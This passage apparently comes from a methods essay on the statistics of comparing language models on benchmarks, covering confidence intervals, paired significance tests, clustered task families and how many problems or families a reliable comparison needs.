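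Larger benchmarks have more statistical power, but often too little to separate models with close scores. Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gave 40 score gaps between pairs of models. Eleven of these gaps were too small to detect with 80% power. They were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. None of the 23 larger gaps was too small to detect.

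### Problems that cannot separate two methods

The number of problems in the formula can be misleading, because some problems contribute nothing to a comparison. Suppose each model makes one attempt, B alone solves b problems, and A alone solves c. Under the null hypothesis, the difference divided by its standard error is:

(b − c) / √(b + c)

The ratio does not depend on the total number of problems. In the AIME example, b was 5 and c was 2, so the ratio is 1.13. It would still be 1.13 if the two models had tied on 2,300 other problems instead of 23.

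This also means that small improvements can't be statistically significant on a small problem set. The coin-toss test from the AIME example needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach p < 0.05. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that, as a result, no measured improvement below 10 points can be significant on its benchmarks of 60 tasks. On 30 problems, the minimum is 20 points.

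Systems can tie on most of a benchmark's tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined published results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguished any of them. The top two systems each solved 396 tasks, and their results differed on only 36. Among the best thirty systems, none of the 29 pairs of adjacently ranked systems differed significantly.

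The number of informative problems depends on which models are compared. Of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 94% were solved by some of the 134 submitted systems and not by others, but those systems included much weaker ones. Two methods applied to the same pretrained model are likely to produce much more similar results. Even a varied group of models can tie on many problems. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve got 143 questions right and all got five wrong, so 36.5% of the benchmark could not separate any pair.

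Deleting the ties enlarges the difference in percentage points and its standard error by the same factor, so it does not make a comparison more powerful. When *Coding Agents Have Converged* rescored the best thirty systems on the 209 tasks that separated the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between neighbors in the ranking. Adding more tasks of the same kind is also inefficient, since most of them would be ties too. The paper estimates that, for a typical pair of neighbors among the leaders, it would take about 26,000 such tasks just to reach significance at the observed rates. A comparison needs far fewer tasks if they are chosen because the models are likely to differ on them.

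Two models can tie on one attempt at a problem that would reveal a difference between them over repeated attempts. For example, A solves problem 3 in the previous section's table 70% of the time and B solves it 90% of the time, so both will often succeed on a single attempt. The models would tie on every attempt at problems 1 and 10, so these problems add no noise. Problem 5, which each model solves 40% of the time, adds noise without containing any difference to detect.

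The number of problems a comparison needs therefore depends on more than their difficulty. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with versions compressed to use less memory. Although GPQA is harder than MMLU, showing that compression had made little difference required almost three times as many questions on MMLU. This was because compression changed whether an answer was correct on 14.0% of MMLU questions but only 4.8% of GPQA questions.

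Very easy and very hard sets make methods hard to compare when they leave no room for a difference. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) tested a method for making reasoning shorter and more accurate. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 1.6 points on AMC 2023, where the model already scored 95.9%, and by 6.9 points on the harder AIME 2025. A 14-billion-parameter model started at 96.9% on AMC, so no method could have gained more than 3.1 points. With one attempt at each of the 40 problems, the smallest detectable difference at that level of accuracy is about 7.7 points by Wang's rule, so even a perfect method's gain would probably go undetected.

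At the other extreme, six of the models in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) scored 0.0% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so those 60 problems cannot show which of the six is best. A set that is too hard can also prevent the training that researchers want to compare. In *DiffCoT*, two of the four base models solved none of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. Those two models produced too few correct answers to learn from, and the paper reports AIME results only for the others.

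### The argument from a single hard problem

Some researchers may think that a benchmark needs fewer tasks if they are very hard. Wang considers this a possible reason to accept small agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks. A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so a score on 100 of them is clearly noisy. But if a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, nobody would object that the sample size was one.

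Wang replies that a success is so informative only when it was very unlikely beforehand, and that the more likely result, a failure, then reveals almost nothing. If models succeed often enough for a benchmark to produce a useful spread of scores, each success is less informative, and the scores are again subject to ordinary noise. To show this, Wang imagines a mixed model that tosses a coin for each problem and submits either A's answer or B's. If A and B solved different problems, the mixed model's score varies with the coin tosses, much as a guesser's score would. If the gap between A and B is no larger than this variation typically produces, it is weak evidence that either is better.

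The objection is still partly right, because problems that a model cannot guess produce less noise. Suppose A never solves any problem in a hard set and B solves 5% of them. The two models then differ only on the problems B solves, and six of these are enough for significance. With about 160 problems, B has an 80% chance of solving at least six. Detecting a 5-point difference between models that each solve about half the problems would take 780 for the same chance of success. Even 160 is far more than one problem, or than the 30 in a year of AIME.

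A single correct solution shows that a model can solve a problem, provided the model did not simply recall the solution. One success is not enough to determine how often the model would solve that problem again, or whether it could solve others of similar difficulty.

A single problem provides even less evidence about two training methods. Suppose checkpoints A and B, one from each method, both have a 10% chance of solving it. If each makes one attempt, there is an 18% chance that exactly one succeeds, and that one will look better. With only one disagreement, the coin-toss test gives p = 1. More attempts would help with this problem. If checkpoint B succeeded on 30 of 100 attempts and checkpoint A on none, B would clearly be better at it. But A might be better at the next hard problem, and a second training run with B's method might produce a model that fails on this one. The researchers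 would also have to test the starting model on the problem, since it may already have been able to solve it.

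## Confidence intervals and tests with few problems

The power formulas use a normal approximation, which is poor for a set of 30 problems. Other intervals and tests suit small sets better because they measure the uncertainty more accurately, though they add no information to the data. Whether a result counts as significant sometimes depends on the method.

### Coverage

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Its coverage is the share of repetitions in which it actually does. The usual interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution.

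The usual 95% confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), uses a standard error calculated from the observed score. If a model solves none or all of the problems, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. With one to three correct answers out of 30, the interval extends below 0%, and with 27 to 29 it extends above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in intervals for models tested on the 15 problems of the second AIME exam of 2025.

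Coverage can also be poor when the interval looks reasonable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 10%, a realistic figure for a small model on AIME. On 30 problems, it has about a 4% chance of solving none and a 14% chance of solving exactly one. One correct answer gives a Wald interval from −3.1% to 9.8%, which just misses the true value. Counting scores of zero and the occasional very high score, the interval misses 19% of the time, so coverage is 81%. If the true accuracy were 9.5%, the same interval would contain it, and coverage would be 94%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls this behavior chaotic and warns that common textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe are unreliable.

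### Simulations with independent problems

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated benchmarks, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), for a total of 80,000 sets. They calculated several kinds of interval for each set, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

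Even with 100 problems, the 95% interval based on the CLT covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation with the same spread of accuracies gives coverage of about 87% with 30 problems, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Coverage is so low with three problems because the four possible scores are equally likely when all accuracies are equally likely. The model therefore solves none or all of the problems half the time, and the interval then has no width.

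The ordinary bootstrap had similar trouble. It draws a new set of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resampled scores form the interval. If the model solved nothing, every resample also scores zero. Two other methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, came close to the intended coverage at every size. A third, the Clopper–Pearson interval, was wider than necessary. (All these results assume independent problems; coverage can be much worse when the problems come from a few task families.)

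Later simulations gave mostly similar results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods on sets of 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case. For paired comparisons of right and wrong answers, no bootstrap variant reached the intended coverage, even with 100 items.

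The Wald and Wilson intervals differ most when a model has only a few attempts at a task that it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) calibrated a simulation to the success rates of agents that operate a computer. With three attempts per task configuration, the Wald interval covered the true success rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval covered it about 95% of the time.

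The Wilson interval can also fall short of its target coverage. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target but drops to 89% with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

### Five intervals for 9 correct out of 30

The Wilson interval fixes the main flaw of the Wald interval by calculating the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. It contains every accuracy θ that satisfies:

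|observed score − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The interval is centered on the score the model would have if it had attempted about four more problems and solved half of them. This keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For 9 correct out of 30, its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of solving 9 or more, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving 9 or fewer. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but makes the interval wider.

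The Bayesian interval in the table starts from a uniform prior, under which every accuracy is equally plausible before the test. Bayes' rule updates this prior with the test results to give a new distribution, called the posterior, and the interval is the middle 95% of the posterior.

| Method | 9 of 30 correct | 0 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 13.6% to 46.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 13.3% to 46.7% | 0% to 0% |
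| Wilson | 16.7% to 47.9% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 14.7% to 49.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 16.7% to 48.0% | 0.1% to 11.2% |

For 9 correct answers, the choice of method moves the limits by at most three or four points, while every interval is more than 30 points wide. The choice matters much more for a model that solved nothing. Its true accuracy could easily be 10%, but the Wald and bootstrap intervals contain only 0%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which gives slightly more weight to very low and very high accuracies than a uniform prior does.

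### The exact paired test

An interval for each model's accuracy does not compare the models. When each model gives one answer per problem, the standard paired test is McNemar's test. Its exact version is the coin-toss test from the AIME example, also known as a sign test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1. If B alone solves b problems, A alone solves c, and b is the larger number:

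p = 2 × (probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses)

If B wins six problems and loses two, the two-sided p-value is 0.29. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight coin tosses, 37 contain at least six heads, and doubling that for a two-sided test gives 74/256. With no losses, five wins give p = 2/32, or 0.0625, and six wins give p = 2/64, or 0.031. B therefore needs a lead of at least six problems, or 20 percentage points on a 30-problem set, to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

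Each problem that B loses to A raises the required lead:

| Problems B loses | Wins B needs | Lead on 30 problems | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 points | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 23 points | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 points | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 points | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 points | 0.041 |

Published comparisons show how large a gap can be without reaching significance. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the model Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items with one prompt and 18 with another. It rejected four items only with the second prompt and one only with the first, so the 15-point improvement has p = 0.38. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) found a 14.3-point gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on German questions with incomplete context (p = 0.39). *PriorProof*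 (2026) compared its measure of a proof technique's novelty with a language model's judgment on 76 pairs of proofs. On 15 pairs only the model was right, and on 8 only the measure was, which gives p = 0.21.

The exact test's false positive rate is usually below the nominal 5% because the number of wins is a whole number. With seven disagreements, for example, the rate is 1.6%. A common adjustment, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. Five wins and no losses then give p = 0.031, so the smallest significant lead on 30 problems is five problems, or 17 percentage points.

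Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for small sets. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 problems, it had a median power of 79%, compared with 76% for the exact test, and its false positive rate stayed close to 5%. But unlike the exact test, it does not guarantee that the rate stays at or below 5%. For example, if two equally good models disagree on exactly five problems, there is a 6.25% chance that one of them wins all five, and the mid-p version would count that result as significant at the 5% level.

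Even on large sets, the version of the test can matter when a result is close to the significance threshold. In Kotawala's HellaSwag comparison, the p-value of 0.049 came from the approximate form of McNemar's test, and the exact form gives 0.054. A researcher who tries several versions and reports the most favorable one raises the risk of a false positive, so it is best to choose the test before seeing the results.

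### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

Papers often give each method's score with its own error bar, and readers conclude that two methods are indistinguishable if the bars overlap. Arawjo lists this among common mistakes in evaluating language models.

Suppose A solves 9 of 30 problems, and B solves the same 9 and 7 more. The Wilson intervals run from 17% to 48% for A and from 36% to 70% for B, an overlap of 12 points. But B solved all seven problems on which the two methods differ, so the exact paired test gives p = 0.016.

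Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap can give a different answer from a significance test, partly because the two methods require different gaps between the scores. If both scores have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96 × s, or 3.92s. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference of 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s, is already significant at the 5% level. Requiring separate intervals amounts to using a significance level of about 0.6%.

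The other reason is that separate intervals don't account for pairing, so they can overlap widely even when one model solved every problem the other solved.

Researchers can avoid the mistake by reporting an interval for the difference. The usual paired interval also has zero width when the models get the same result on every problem. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding two problems to the data, one win and one loss, before applying the usual formula. For B's seven wins and no losses, it runs from 5 to 39 points. If the two models had identical results on all 30 problems, it would run from −9 to +9 points, which describes the tie more fairly than a zero-width interval.

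### Tests for averaged scores

McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result per problem from each method. When researchers average several attempts, each problem has a fractional score, and they can use a permutation test instead. If the two methods were interchangeable, the difference between their scores on each problem would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test computes the total difference for all combinations of signs, or a large random sample of them, and p is the share of totals at least as far from zero as the observed one. With a single attempt per problem, this gives the same result as the exact McNemar test.

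Suppose two checkpoints had the average scores in the earlier table of ten problems. Their scores differed by +0.2, +0.3, +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.2 on six problems and were equal on the other four, for a total difference of 1.0. The six nonzero differences can take 64 combinations of signs. Six of these give a total of at least 1.0 or at most −1.0, so p = 6/64, or 0.09.

Resampling the ten differences with the paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero and makes B's advantage look significant. Wang shows that the sign test and the bootstrap give nearly the same answer on large sets. But the bootstrap's variance is smaller, and the gap matters most when one model wins nearly all the disagreements, which is the only kind of result that can be significant on small sets.

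Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for scores that are not simply right or wrong, but his main simulations used sets of 500 problems. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a permutation test on the ranks of the differences. A permutation test is therefore safer for a single year of AIME. The paired bootstrap is adequate for a set the size of MATH-500 and directly gives a confidence interval.

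Both methods have to treat the problem as the unit of analysis. Treating 16 attempts at each of 30 problems as 480 independent answers gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a model with A's success rates, but the correct value for similar problems in general is 6.5. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites the same error in tests of code generation, where pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

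### The case for Bayesian intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for most small comparisons. They argue that the calculation takes little compute and extends easily to cases where other good intervals are hard to find. It also gives the probability that one model is better than another, which many readers mistakenly think a p-value gives.

The main worry is how much the prior affects the estimate. If a model solves S of n problems, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of (S + 1)/(n + 2), as though the model had attempted two more problems and solved one. This moves a score of 3 out of 10 from 30% to 33%, and 9 out of 30 from 30% to 31%. A more informative prior has a much larger effect. If earlier results suggest an accuracy of 40% and a researcher gives them the weight of 20 problems, the estimate becomes 37% after 3 correct out of 10 and 34% after 9 out of 30. The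 prior supplies two thirds of the information in the first case and two fifths in the second.

A frequentist, who judges methods by how often they err in repeated use, would first object to the simulations. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian interval for a single model assumes. This guarantees that the interval's coverage averages 95% for any number of problems, but coverage at a particular accuracy can be lower. For a model whose true accuracy is 2%, the Bayesian interval on a 30-problem set contains that accuracy 88% of the time, and the Wilson interval 98%. If the model can't solve any problems, the Bayesian interval never contains the true accuracy, because it starts at 0.1%.

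Bowyer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the tests with other distributions and with fixed accuracies. When the true accuracies were more concentrated than the prior assumed, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide on small sets, but their coverage was generally at least as good as the CLT intervals' coverage. These results are a good argument against the Wald interval, but they do not show that Bayesian intervals are better than Wilson's.

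The prior matters more when comparing two methods. Independent uniform priors on two accuracies imply a one-in-four chance that the models differ by more than 50 points, which is implausible for two post-training methods applied to the same pretrained model. Bowyer and colleagues' paired method adds a prior that favors a positive correlation between the models' results, but keeps the uniform priors on accuracy. In their simulations, it had better coverage on small sets than paired intervals based on the CLT or the bootstrap. Arawjo later found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than this Bayesian method. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items.

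Bayesian and frequentist conclusions can diverge when two methods disagree on few problems. Suppose B wins four problems and loses none. With a uniform prior on the share of disagreements that B would win in the long run, the posterior probability that B is better is 97%. A frequentist would object that if the methods were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way one time in eight, so acting on such results would produce many false gains. A Bayesian could respond that the uniform prior was a poor choice because large advantages are rare. A prior equivalent to 18 earlier disagreements, split evenly, lowers the probability to 80%. Because the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when there are so few disagreements, a paper that reports such a probability should also show how it changes under a more skeptical prior.

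Prior information is most useful when it comes from measurements. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions to measure how difficult each question was for models of different ability. They used the results to estimate where a new model ranks among the six. The most likely rank had a probability of at least 65% for every model they tested with 20 questions, but this fell below 50% with 10 or fewer. These rankings were coarse, since the six models' scores ranged from 14% to 82% and were nearly 14 points apart on average. Most reported differences between post-training methods are much smaller.

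## When whole families of tasks are held out

The intervals and tests in the previous section treat each problem as independent evidence. When researchers hold out whole task families, this overstates how much evidence the problems provide about other families.

### Why instances of one family overlap

One of the six functions that Pang and Wang held out replaces each digit in a string with the absolute difference between that digit and the next. A model that works out how to reverse this can repeat the same steps for almost any output, while one that doesn't will fail almost every time. The results on 50 instances therefore make the results on the next 50 fairly predictable.

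A paired comparison removes some of this overlap by canceling the difficulty that A and B share, but B's accuracy gain over A can still vary between functions. For example, B's training might help a lot with functions that compare neighboring digits but not with those that keep a running total.

### The clustered standard error

A clustered standard error allows for this overlap. Miller gives a version for paired comparisons. For each instance, one takes the difference between the two models' scores and subtracts the mean difference over all N instances. One then adds up these deviations within each family:

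clustered standard error = √(sum over families of (family's total deviation)²) / N

If instances of a family tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error is large. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

When all families have the same number of instances, the calculation uses only the gain on each family. In the extreme example from the first section, the second model gained 100 points on one of six functions and nothing on the other five, so the mean gain was 16.7 points. The deviations from that mean are 83.3 points for one function and −16.7 for each of the others. Their squares add up to about 8,333, and dividing the square root of that sum by six gives a standard error of 15.2 points. The mean gain is 1.1 standard errors, compared with nearly nine when every instance counts as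 independent.

Even 15.2 is slightly too low, because the formula does not account for estimating the mean from the same six values. The usual standard error of six averages, their standard deviation divided by √6, corrects for this and gives 16.7 points. For families of equal size, this suggests simply calculating the gain on each family and analyzing those gains as the data.

Researchers can also fit a mixed-effects regression, which estimates several sources of variation at once, but they have to include the right ones. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A regression with a term for the difficulty of each subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a term for the difficulty of each question lowered it to 1.30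 points, close to the 1.28 points from an ordinary paired test. Neither term allows one model's advantage to vary between subjects, so the 1.30-point standard error applies only to those 14 subjects. To support a claim about new subjects, the regression would need a third term for that variation.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar instances of the same family are. For a paired comparison, it is the share of the variance in the differences that comes from variation between families:

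ρ = family variance / (family variance + remaining variance)

If every instance has variance v and any two instances of a family have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over N instances, with m in each family, is:

variance of the mean = (v / N) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The second factor, the design effect, accounts for each instance's own variance and the variance it shares with the m − 1 others in its family. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent instances that would be equally informative.

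If instances of the same function have a correlation of 0.1, Pang and Wang's 1,024 instances of six functions have a design effect of 1 + 170 × 0.1, or about 18, and are equivalent to about 57 independent instances. More instances of the same six functions can raise this effective sample size to at most 6 / 0.1 = 60, so generating a million more would add the equivalent of about three independent instances.

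The correlation matters a lot. For each correlation, the last column of this table gives the implied standard deviation of the gain across families, assuming one attempt per instance and a total variance of 0.25.

| Correlation | Design effect | 1,024 instances are worth | Unlimited instances | Spread of the gain across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 380 | 600 | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 108 | 120 | 11 points |
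| 0.1 | 18 | 57 | 60 | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 86 | 12 | 12 | 35 points |

Ignoring the overlap produces many false gains. Suppose two methods are equally good on average over all possible functions, but the gain varies enough between functions that gains on instances of the same function have a correlation of 0.1. A test that treats the 1,024 instances as independent would give a significant result about 64% of the time instead of 5%.

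Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two standard errors, and the last column is calculated from it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Worth in independent questions |
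|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

These figures are for a single model's score. The effect may be smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage that is hard for both models cancels out. But these benchmarks have hundreds of groups, whereas a study with six held-out puzzles has only six.

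The correlation is awkward for planning because it depends on the number of attempts. Averaging over many attempts removes answer noise, which makes the estimate more precise but also raises the correlation and lowers the effective sample size. The calculations below instead use the spread of the gain across families, which doesn't change with the number of attempts.

### How many families a comparison needs

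With only a few families, researchers must estimate both the mean gain and its spread from the same few values. Those values may lie close together by chance, which makes the result look more precise than it is. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier. In the table below, the gain has a standard deviation of 5 points across families, and each family has enough instances to measure its gain almost exactly. The last column gives the actual coverage of a 95% interval that combines Miller's clustered formula with the usual 1.96.

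| Families | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Typical interval around the mean gain | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ±45 points | 60% |
| 3 | 4.3 | ±12 points | 75% |
| 5 | 2.8 | ±6 points | 85% |
| 6 | 2.6 | ±5 points | 87% |
| 10 | 2.3 | ±4 points | 90% |

Two families are almost useless for a general claim. If a method gains 10 points on one and 14 on the other, the mean is 12 points with a standard error of 2, but the 95% interval runs from −13 to +37.

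A paired t-test on the family gains uses the same multipliers. For 80% power, it needs about this many families:

| True mean gain | Gain varies by 5 points | Gain varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 | 34 |
| 3 points | 24 | 90 |
| 2 points | 52 | 199 |

These are minimums because they assume the gain on each family is known exactly. With 100 instances per family and one attempt at each, detecting a 5-point gain that varies by 5 points across families takes about 18 families instead of 10. Even with unlimited instances, six families give only about 50% power to detect that gain.

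The exact sign test from the previous section can also compare methods across families if we count the families each method wins. Five wins out of five are not significant at the 5% level, so five families are too few, however large the gains are. With six families, one method has to win all six for the result to be significant. If its true gain averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across families, the chance of that is about 35%.

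The t-test can reach significance with five families if the gains are similar in size. However, it assumes that the gains are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this. A method that helps enormously with one kind of puzzle and not at all with most others would violate this assumption.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran their coverage simulation with clustered questions, letting each simulated model's accuracy vary between clusters. On small sets, neither the ordinary interval based on the normal curve nor its clustered version had the right coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size.

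The clustering in this simulation was unusually strong, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6. The Bayesian model also had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data. The comparison did not include a t-interval calculated from cluster averages, which would have corrected part of the error. The simulation is still good evidence that a clustered standard error is not enough when there are few clusters.

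### How much gains vary between families

The number of families needed depends mainly on how much the gain varies between them, which researchers can only learn by testing several. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured how much scores vary across languages. They tested four language models on the same reading questions in several languages, repeating the tests with new answers and resampled questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, but on average only 0.7 to 1.5 points between repetitions within a language.

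The difference between two of the models, Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B, even changed direction:

| Language | Clarus-7B minus gemma2-9B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.1 points | 1.5 |
| Chinese | −6.3 points | 1.5 |
| English | +8.8 points | 2.0 |
| German | −9.0 points | 1.5 |
| Greek | +1.0 points | 1.6 |
| Hindi | +1.3 points | 1.5 |

A researcher who tested only English would confidently conclude that Clarus is better, and one who tested only German would be even more confident that gemma is. Over these six languages, the mean difference is −0.7 points with a standard deviation of 6.3, which gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +6 points for the mean difference across languages in general. Clarus and gemma are separate models, and the difference between two post-training methods applied to the same model would probably vary less from language to language. Even so, the 5-point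 spread used in the calculations above is not pessimistic.

### Studies with few held-out families

Pang and Wang compared two training mixtures. The first contained only functions that give the same output for several inputs, and the second added functions for which each output has exactly one input. Both mixtures produced models that solved 91% to 92% of the basic held-out test, so the comparison depended on four harder tests. Three used the same six functions with longer strings, more answers to find, or both. The fourth used six other functions, which change the length of the string.

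On the length-changing functions, the second mixture won in all three training runs, averaging 21.7% accuracy against 5.3% for the first. Whether this 16.4-point gain would extend to new functions depends on how evenly it is spread over the six. If its standard deviation across the functions is below about 16 points, the 95% interval excludes zero. If the whole gain came from two functions, the interval would run from about −10 to +43 points. Further training runs tested on the same six functions would not settle whether the gain extends to new ones.

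Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They retrained both models on a new set of 18 functions and held out six more. The second mixture again did better on the harder tests, but the new functions were easier, and accuracy fell less when the strings became longer or the questions required more answers. The size of the effect therefore depended on which functions they chose.

Some studies have many instances but few families. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways, for example by reversing the digits of every number or by adding a constant to every result. They generated five test sets of 405 problems each and found that most models' scores were stable, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 2.9 points between sets. All five sets use the same nine rules, so this stability shows that 405 problems are enough to measure performance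 on those rules. A tenth rule could still give a very different score, since some of the nine were much harder than others.

Families can also be too closely related to count separately. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained copies of the same model on 14 styles of worked solution to GSM8K problems and tested how well each style generalized to five other sets. The best style, in which the model writes a program that a computer then runs, averaged 43.4%, and the next best averaged 40.1%.

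All five sets are modifications of GSM8K. Three change the wording and difficulty of the problems, one adds irrelevant sentences, and one requires harder arithmetic. Running a program should especially help with hard arithmetic, so the arithmetic set alone may account for much of the lead. The five sets are good evidence about altered school word problems, but as a sample of reasoning problems in general, they are closer to one family than to five.

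### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists had this argument decades earlier. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, on R-bloggers, traces it to a 1964 paper by Coleman and to Herbert Clark, who popularized it in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose an experimenter finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test that treats only the people as a random sample shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. It does not show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because the experimenter might have happened to choose easy nouns.

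Such a test treats the words as fixed, as if any repetition of the experiment would use the same ones. Treating them as random allows for the fact that another experimenter might choose different words. In a benchmark, task families correspond to the words, and attempts or training runs correspond to the people.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests that allowed for only one of the two samples could, in extreme cases, have at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Schuurman (2011) gives an example in which an effect was significant across participants and marginally significant across items, but a test that allowed for both gave p = 0.195.

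Later work on statistical power showed that when the stimuli are also a sample, adding participants typically does not bring power close to 100%. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low if there are few of them. The 50% power with six families and unlimited instances is one such maximum.

Not all psychologists accepted Clark's remedy. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers et al. (1999) acknowledged that his critique had changed how researchers analyzed their data, but argued that researchers had often misapplied it. In Schuurman's summary of the argument, experimenters rarely choose words at random and often match them across conditions for properties such as difficulty. Careful matching greatly reduces the bias that Clark described.

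Comparisons of post-training methods are already ideally matched because both models attempt exactly the same instances, so neither method can be given easier families. The gain can still vary between families, because a family that is equally hard for both methods at the start can suit one method's training better. Raaijmakers's reply addresses unequal difficulty, which pairing already solves, but not this variation in the gain, which is the problem that matters here.

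### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, also from psychology, extends this reasoning to several sources of variation at once. It measures reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being compared. A reliability of 1 means repeating the measurement under new conditions would give the same ranking, and 0 means the scores contain only noise.

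Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. An agent's results depend on its model and on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. For ranking models on one benchmark, their formula is:

reliability = M / (M + MT / T + MS / S + R / (T × S))

M is the variance in the models' average ability across tasks and scaffolds. MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, and MS how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. R is the remaining variance, T is the number of tasks, and S is the number of scaffolds. Differences in difficulty that affect every model equally do not appear because they don't change the ranking.

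Suppose M is 1, MT is 2, MS is 1 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the scaffold term stays at 1/2. Four scaffolds with 25 tasks each take the same number of attempts and give 0.73.

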